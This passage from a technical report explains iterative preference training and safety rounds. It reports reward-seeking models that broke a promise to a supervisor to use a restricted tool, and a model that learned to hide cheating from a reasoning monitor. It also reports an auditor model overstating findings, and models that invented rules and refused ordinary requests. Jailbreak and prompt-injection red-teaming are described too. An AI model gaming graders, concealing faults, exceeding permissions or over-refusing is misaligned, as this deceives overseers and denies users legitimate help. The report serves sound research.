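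*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which a response's score is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the exact solution squares every probability and rescales the results. A model that gives one of two answers 60% of the time would then give it 69%, 84% and 96% of the time after one, two and three rounds. This helps when the model's more likely answer is usually right, but makes the model more consistently wrong when that answer is wrong, and the data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

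A model that judges itself without any standard can drift in many directions. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. All 60 runs used the same model and prompts, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model this small is a poor judge. But the spread between runs suggests that small accidents early in training can determine what a self-judging model comes to reward.

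### How repeated rounds narrow a model's answers

Repeated rounds can also go wrong when every label is an honest human judgment. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied a single prompt with $K$ possible responses and worked out what happens when each round's policy supplies the next round's data. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that has a convenient exact solution:

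$$\pi_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\odot \mathrm{softmax}(\beta P\mu)$$

- $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the new policy, a list of the probabilities of the $K$ responses.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a list of the same kind.
- $P$ is a table of preferences. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the chance that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $P_{ii}$ is ½.
- $\mu$ is the sampling distribution, the probability that each response turns up in a comparison.
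- $P\mu$ therefore gives each response's average chance of beating a randomly sampled one.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy reacts. It works the opposite way to the $\beta$ in DPO, so a larger value means a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy.
- Softmax turns a list of numbers $z_i$ into probabilities, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and $\propto$ means rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1.

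Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 70% of people prefer A. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 5 and that the policy, the reference policy and the sampling all start at 50–50. A randomly sampled opponent is A half the time and B half the time, so A's average chance of winning is $0.5\times0.5 + 0.5\times0.7 = 0.6$, and B's is $0.5\times0.3 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.4$. Multiplying the difference of 0.2 by $\beta$ gives 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and A's share rises from 50% to 73%.

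What happens next depends on the reference policy.

| Reference policy in each new round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 50–50 policy | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| An equal blend of the original and the latest policy | 73% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| The latest policy | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, and no round adds information about them. With only two responses, the difference of 0.2 also stays the same whichever response the developer samples more often. The rows therefore differ only because of the reference policy. When the latest policy becomes the reference, each round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, so four rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a quarter as strong. Eventually the model stops producing B, even though 30% of people prefer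 it.

This concentration would be welcome for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but for a poem or personal advice it removes variety that people wanted. It also leaves later rounds with less to compare, a problem that *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* found in practice.

### Sampling, blending and the risk of collapse

To cover recipes between these extremes, Chen and colleagues use two settings that both run from 0 to 1. The first, $\alpha$, is the weight of the latest policy in the reference policy. The table's rows have $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. The second, $\lambda$, is the share of comparisons that use on-policy responses, with the rest coming from a fixed source:

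$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}\propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha},\qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$, and $\pi_0$ is the fixed source of responses.

The researchers proved that if preferences form a consistent ranking, and are stronger between responses further apart in that ranking, the danger of collapse depends mainly on the ratio $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. As the ratio grows, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the top response. With $\alpha = 1$, it ends up giving only that response. Even $\alpha = 0.9$ offers little protection, since A's share in the two-response example would still rise above 99.9% after enough rounds.

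On-policy sampling adds to the concentration when there are many responses. Good responses nearly always beat poor ones, so comparisons with poor responses barely distinguish the good ones from each other. As the policy improves, it samples more good responses, and the comparisons begin to distinguish even the top few.

Fresh samples from the current policy can correct a ranking distorted by easy wins over poor responses. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. If a developer samples all three equally, B has the highest average chance of winning, at 66%, and A has only about 51%. Training would make B the most probable response, although a majority prefers A to B. Once the policy seldom writes C, A has the higher average. A developer who keeps using fresh samples can limit the policy's concentration on a few responses through the reference policy instead.

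A fixed reference policy is the clearest safeguard in this theory. That fits the evidence from Dong and colleagues, whose rounds were stable and had a fixed reference, in contrast to Wolf and colleagues' simulation, which had none. Choosing a more varied starting model helps much less. Chen and colleagues point out that the starting model's influence fades with each round when the latest policy makes up most of the reference.

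### Preferences that go in circles

A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Say three annotators rank a brief, a warm and a detailed reply to the same email from best to worst. One ranks them brief, warm, detailed. Another ranks them warm, detailed, brief, and the last ranks them detailed, brief, warm. Two of the three prefer brief to warm, two prefer warm to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief.

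In such a case, the best reply depends on what the policy currently writes. If most replies are brief, detailed ones win the comparisons and become more common. Warm replies then beat the detailed ones, and brief replies beat the warm ones, so the cycle starts again. The policy never settles, even though each round follows its own labels correctly.

Chen and colleagues worked out when this happens for three responses that start out equally likely. If each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the policy keeps oscillating when

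$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

With majorities of 70% ($a = 0.2$), $\beta = 5$ and only on-policy samples ($\lambda = 1$), the second term is 0.33, so oscillation begins once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. If the latest policy always becomes the reference ($\alpha = 1$), the first term is 1, so any on-policy sampling leads to oscillation.

The researchers also give a condition that guarantees the policy will settle, whatever the preferences and wherever it starts:

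$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2<1$$

The expression $\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2$ measures how far the preferences are from even splits. It is the largest factor by which the table, with ½ subtracted from each entry, can stretch a list of numbers. In the example it is about 0.35, so the guarantee holds only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. Many settings that fail this condition will still be stable. Based on the condition, a developer who sees the policy swing back and forth can try strengthening the penalty, adding responses from a fixed source, or moving the reference policy back toward the original model.

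### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the theory with NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, in which people rated each response on several qualities. They took four responses to a prompt and picked a quality at random for each pair. They used the logistic function to turn the difference between the pair's ratings on that quality into a preference. This gave 4,924 tables of preferences with a consistent ranking and 118 with a cycle. They applied the update 3,000 times to each table with different settings.

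The results matched the theory. On the cyclic tables, raising either $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ led to larger swings on average, though their size varied a lot between tables. On the consistent tables, raising either setting made the policy less varied, and at the highest settings it gave almost only the top response. The researchers report similar results for DPO.

Each "policy" in these simulations was a list of four probabilities rather than a language model, so the simulations don't capture how training on one prompt changes a model's answers to others. The cycles also come partly from the method, which might compare one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity. Even so, only about 2% of the tables contained cycles. For most prompts, a gradual loss of variety looks like a bigger risk than oscillation.

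Developers can check for this loss of variety by drawing several responses to the same prompts after every round and measuring how much they differ. Meta and Anthropic both had to compensate for it in their early campaigns.

### Learning what the evaluator rewards

In their theory, Chen and colleagues treat the evaluator's preferences as the goal. In practice, the evaluator is only a proxy for what developers want, and a model might learn to work out what the evaluator will reward and aim for that instead. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, where the evaluator is usually called a grader.

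A model that pursues the real goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave the same way whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

1. They trained one copy of a model on made-up news articles, papers and textbooks. According to these documents, the grader rewards one style of programming while users prefer the opposite style.
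2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used the first style. The difference between the two rates is the "grader gap". A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Swapping the preferences matters because a single set of documents might simply prime the model to use one style. The researchers repeated the test, replacing the users with either the model's developer or a fictional EU regulation.

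Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their preferences among the other authorities changed little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

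The measure also gave the expected results in models with known tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on its tasks had a gap of 86 points. But the unmodified model had a gap of 33, so a moderate gap doesn't show that something unusual happened in training. The effect may not be general, because *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same effect.

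### When a penalty teaches concealment

An evaluator can also teach a model to hide a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The small run was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

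Words about cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common, so checking only the reasoning would have given a false impression of success. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cases rose by the same 26%, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

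### Whether more varied training helps

Varied prompts may not stop a model from learning to aim for whatever the grader rewards, because that strategy works on every task, whereas a trick that works on one task often fails on another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

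As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 training updates come from one environment, all of them can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they come from 100 environments, only about 10 can reinforce each local trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a general strategy of pleasing the grader. Being genuinely helpful is also a general strategy, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking over good behaviour when the grader is accurate. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can similarly come to dominate if training is varied enough.

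### What carries over to datasets built in rounds

These findings come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy may go through thousands of updates against the same grader. Three or four rounds of DPO optimise much less strongly against the grader, and nobody has yet measured the grader gap across such rounds, so the percentages don't apply to them. The basic mechanism is still present, because an evaluator that picks the chosen responses in every round selects for features it scores highly, and the next policy produces more of them.

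The Google case applies most directly. If a developer filters out every response whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, or marks it as rejected, responses that take the same shortcut without mentioning it stay in the data, some of them as chosen responses. The next model therefore learns not to mention shortcuts. It is safer to judge only the solution, for example by running hidden tests on a program, so that the reasoning remains useful for spotting problems.

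Varying the evaluators is probably a better defence than varying the prompts alone. If an evaluator that did not label the data checks the finished model, a habit that only the labeller scores highly should show up as a gap between the two sets of scores. Related judge models share biases, so the outside evaluator needs to be a model from a different family or, for a sample of responses, a person. Ordinary ability tests also help, as they did with the collapsed Gemma policies in Oh and colleagues' study.

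Asking a judge to compare two outputs can work better than asking it to score each one separately. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Comparing two investigations of the same target worked better. The training also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the model raised too many false alarms. With half of the training on such targets, it correctly avoided false alarms 99.6% of the time and scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model. The equivalent for a preference dataset is to include prompts where the trait the evaluator favours is a mistake, such as short questions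 for a judge that favours long answers.

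## Rounds aimed at harmful and over-cautious answers

Developers can collect most preference data by sampling what users ask, but this finds few safety failures because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the model mishandles 5% of those. A random sample of 20,000 requests then contains about 20 dangerous ones and about one failure. If a round of training cuts the failure rate to 1%, finding one failure takes about 100,000 requests. Developers therefore have to search for prompts that expose failures, and search again after each round, because many of the old prompts no longer work on the new model.

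Training a model to avoid harmful answers can make it over-cautious, and training it to be less cautious can make it give harmful answers. The easiest way for a model to avoid harmful answers is to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. This leads to what developers call over-refusal, where the model also refuses ordinary questions.

### The cycle

A safety round has the same structure as any other, but each step needs extra work.

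1. Developers look for prompts that the current model handles badly. Human testers try to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), attacker models do the same automatically, and classifiers pick out suspicious conversations from usage logs.
2. They sort the failures by type of harm and decide what a good answer would be, which may be a refusal, a partial answer or a full one.
3. People or models write better answers, or an evaluator picks the best of several samples. The failed answer can become the rejected response in a preference pair.
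4. Developers add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and mix everything with general training data.
5. They retrain the model and test it on new attacks, old failures and harmless requests. Whatever still fails goes into the next round.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes parts of this cycle. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as web pages. Astra's rate of resisting these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also retested jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing, then ran new automated attacks.

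Tests built from past failures favour the newest model. Suppose two models are equally safe and each fails on a different, random 5% of prompts. On a test of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second about 95%. OpenAI acknowledges that older models score poorly on its fixed jailbreak tests partly because attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those models. A fairer comparison uses attackers that adapt to each model's answers over several turns, and Astra beat earlier models on that test too. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise them.

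### Anthropic's harmlessness data

Anthropic's 2022 campaign, with its weekly updates, collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from the model and to choose the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so workers could explore how harmful the model's answers would become. Harmlessness conversations therefore tended to get worse as they went on, unlike helpfulness conversations, which tended to improve.

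Helpfulness data and harmlessness data conflict, since a helpful reply to a harmful request is usually the wrong one. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and the performance of larger models depended less on the exact proportions.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to balance in the policies. At one stage, many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. A model could score well on harmful prompts by recognising them and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. The data also contained few examples of better replies, because after the first turn each conversation had continued from the worse response. The policy's harmlessness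 scores reached the top of the range in the data while its helpfulness scores were still well inside it, so training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

Later rounds couldn't correct this. The harmlessness data had 42,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, 2,000 from the best-of-16 stage and none from the policies that Anthropic updated weekly. Anthropic collected comparisons from those policies only for the helpfulness data.

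Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers also recommended having workers choose the better response, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Workers need clear instructions for this task, because in early trials some were confused by having to provoke harmful answers and then pick the least harmful one. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI-generated ones.

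### Two labels for each response

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. Response A gives a method that works, and response B declines and suggests talking to the partner. A does more of what the user asked, but B is less harmful. An annotator who can record only one preference has to decide which quality matters more, and the record doesn't show how they decided.

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) therefore collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their dataset has 166,800 preference records, some with both preferences and others with a single overall one. It also has 265,000 prompt-response pairs that people and AI labelled as safe or unsafe, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Models wrote most of the 44,600 prompts, one harm category at a time, with the aim of producing minor, moderate and severe versions.

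The helpfulness preferences train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness data trains a "cost model" $C$, which gives more harmful responses a higher number. Comparisons alone would leave this number without a zero point, as with any Bradley-Terry score. The safety labels supply one through an extra term in the loss for each response:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the response is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. When people graded the safety of responses separately, their boundary between safe and unsafe matched a cost of about zero.

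With a zero point, developers can set a limit on harm instead of always rewarding more caution. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier project from the same group, trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Once the model is safe enough on average, further caution does little to improve the training objective, which addresses the imbalance in Anthropic's policies. But because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

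Ji and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on three small Llama-based models. After training with separate labels, the Llama 3 version beat its starting model on harmlessness 92.5% of the time and on helpfulness 87.8% of the time. With single labels, the figures were 86.8% and 82.5%. The single-label models were trained with ordinary RLHF without a cost limit, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

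### Answers written from a policy

Labels mark which answers are acceptable, but the model has to infer why. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach reasoning models the rules themselves. OpenAI used this method for o1 and later models in that series.

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gathered safety prompts and sorted them by policy category.
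3. For each prompt, the software added the written policy for that category to the model's instructions. The model reasoned about how the policy applied and then answered.
4. A judge model that could see the policy scored the results, and the software filtered out poor ones.
5. The software deleted the policy from the instructions but kept the reasoning and the answer. SFT on these records taught the model to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.
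6. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same judge supplying the reward.

People wrote the policies but none of the reasoning or answers. Developers can regenerate the examples when a policy changes. This method puts the policy's text into the training data through the model's reasoning, whereas Constitutional AI used its principles only to produce revised answers and labels.

OpenAI (2024) published results for both kinds of error in the o1 system card. Higher is better in every row.

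| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic WildChat conversations: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmful requests with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous): answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | 96% |

The models differ in much more than their safety training, so these figures don't isolate the recipe's effect. The earlier o1-preview did better than o1 on both difficult harmful requests (93.4%) and XSTest (97.6%). *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports a small outside check in which o1 handled 17 of 20 harmful prompts safely and GPT-4o handled 13, but o1 refused two of 20 harmless prompts and GPT-4o refused none.

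Reasoning about rules can cause over-refusal when a model invents a rule. Among about 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts, an automatic monitor found 91 in which the model made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application, and the model refused because it reasoned that this might count as cheating.

*STAR-1* (2025) is a public version of the recipe, with about 1,000 examples. It sets out policies for eight safety categories, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and uses DeepSeek-R1 to reason from them. Training on these examples raised safety scores by an average of 40% and lowered reasoning scores by about 1.1%.

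### Judging the answer instead of the request

When a model is trained to decide whether to refuse, its response depends heavily on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. One of these responses was wrong, depending on whether the details are dangerous.

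For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the deliberative alignment recipe but gave the model three options: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, or a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied to get the final reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. The scores below are invented.

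| Response to an ambiguous request | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Multiplication prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious safety violation. But an answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a bare refusal, as the last row shows.

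Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. One used the new approach, and the other was trained to refuse. The new version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the other's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other more helpful in 30%.

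An automatic grader also scored the new version's safe answers to malicious requests more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and safety advice the next lowest. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgment and never saw OpenAI's policy.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

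If a safety dataset contains only harmful prompts, a model trained on it learns to prefer refusals whatever the prompt. When 90% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones are refusals, always preferring the refusal gets 90% of the pairs right. To prevent this, developers can add an equal number of harmless prompts with similar wording, where the chosen response answers and the rejected one refuses. Refusals then make up 45% of the chosen responses and 55% of the rejected ones, so always preferring the refusal gets only 45% of the pairs right, slightly worse than guessing.

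The harmless prompts need to be close to the boundary with harmful ones. XSTest includes "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Other prompts ask for a translation of a threatening sentence or raise a sensitive topic for an ordinary reason. Once a model answers these reliably, adding more of them helps little, so developers need new prompts drawn from the current model's mistaken refusals.

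Developers have to report both how often a model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model could bring either rate to zero by refusing everything or nothing. Anthropic tests each Claude model on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive topics. The first row below comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary, and the others come from *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

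| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

The tests changed between system cards, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Mythos Preview almost never refused a harmless request but gave about three times as many unsafe answers as Opus 4.6. Nearly all the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than 25% of the time. A high average can therefore hide a serious weakness in one category, and that category is the obvious target for the next round.

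Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how common and how serious each error is. At these rates, if a million requests on sensitive topics included 2% that were harmful, Mythos Preview would give 432 unsafe answers and refuse 588 harmless requests, while Opus 4.6 would give 146 unsafe answers and refuse 6,958 harmless requests. Mythos Preview would therefore make about 22 fewer needless refusals for each additional unsafe answer, which may be a good trade if the harms are mild but a terrible one if they are severe.

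Other releases from 2025 and 2026 also moved in different directions:

- In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 handled 98.76% of harmful requests safely, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*.
- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding-related security tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.
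- The same month, Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but some worse answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed these by changing the instructions that the Claude app gives the model, and planned to address them in the training of later models.
- In July, Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of safe answers with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, according to Anthropic.
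- In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
- GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects, according to OpenAI. For users whom OpenAI flags as high-risk, the model can also refuse a wider range of requests.

Errors on the standard tests are now so rare that Anthropic added harder versions of both in February 2026.

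### When experts look for the failures

The same cycle can target failures other than harm. Sencar, Beka and colleagues used it in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) to align a model with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts in three teams spent about a year writing questions and comparing answers from three models side by side, including the model to be trained. They marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable.

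The experts then wrote, edited or approved a good answer to each question they kept. Each unacceptable answer became the rejected response in a preference pair, and the chosen response was either the approved answer or an acceptable answer from another model. These pairs came from the search for failures, so they needed no separate round of labelling. The dataset has 2,782 demonstrations for 2,546 questions, and 5,386 preference pairs for 2,243 of them. An expert wrote the chosen response in 91% of the pairs.

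The researchers mixed this data into the normal training of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where it made up about 0.1% of the demonstrations and 3% of the preference pairs. The three team leads then judged answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The remaining judgments in each row were ties or cases where both answers failed.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Second model preferred |
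|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations vs. original training | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| New demonstrations and pairs vs. original training | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| New demonstrations and pairs vs. new demonstrations only | 28.0% | 20.9% |

The demonstrations clearly helped, and scores on general Arabic and English benchmarks barely changed. The benefit of the preference pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.17), and some answers got worse after the researchers added the pairs.

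The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judges had helped write the framework and often disagreed about individual answers, with an overall kappa of 0.14. The new models' answers were also more than twice as long as the original's, and longer answers won more often. Sencar and colleagues point out that the framework asks for context and reasons, which take more words, but they can't tell whether the judges preferred that added content or just longer answers.

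The preference pairs may have added little because they mostly repeated what the demonstrations had taught. The model had already learned to imitate the experts' answers, and most of the rejected answers came from other models or from a version from before this training. A second search, using the newly trained model's answers, would show which failures remained and produce pairs that match its current behaviour. Some of those failures would probably be over-cautious, since the judges still found answers in which the model avoided taking a position or refused questions it could have answered using the framework.
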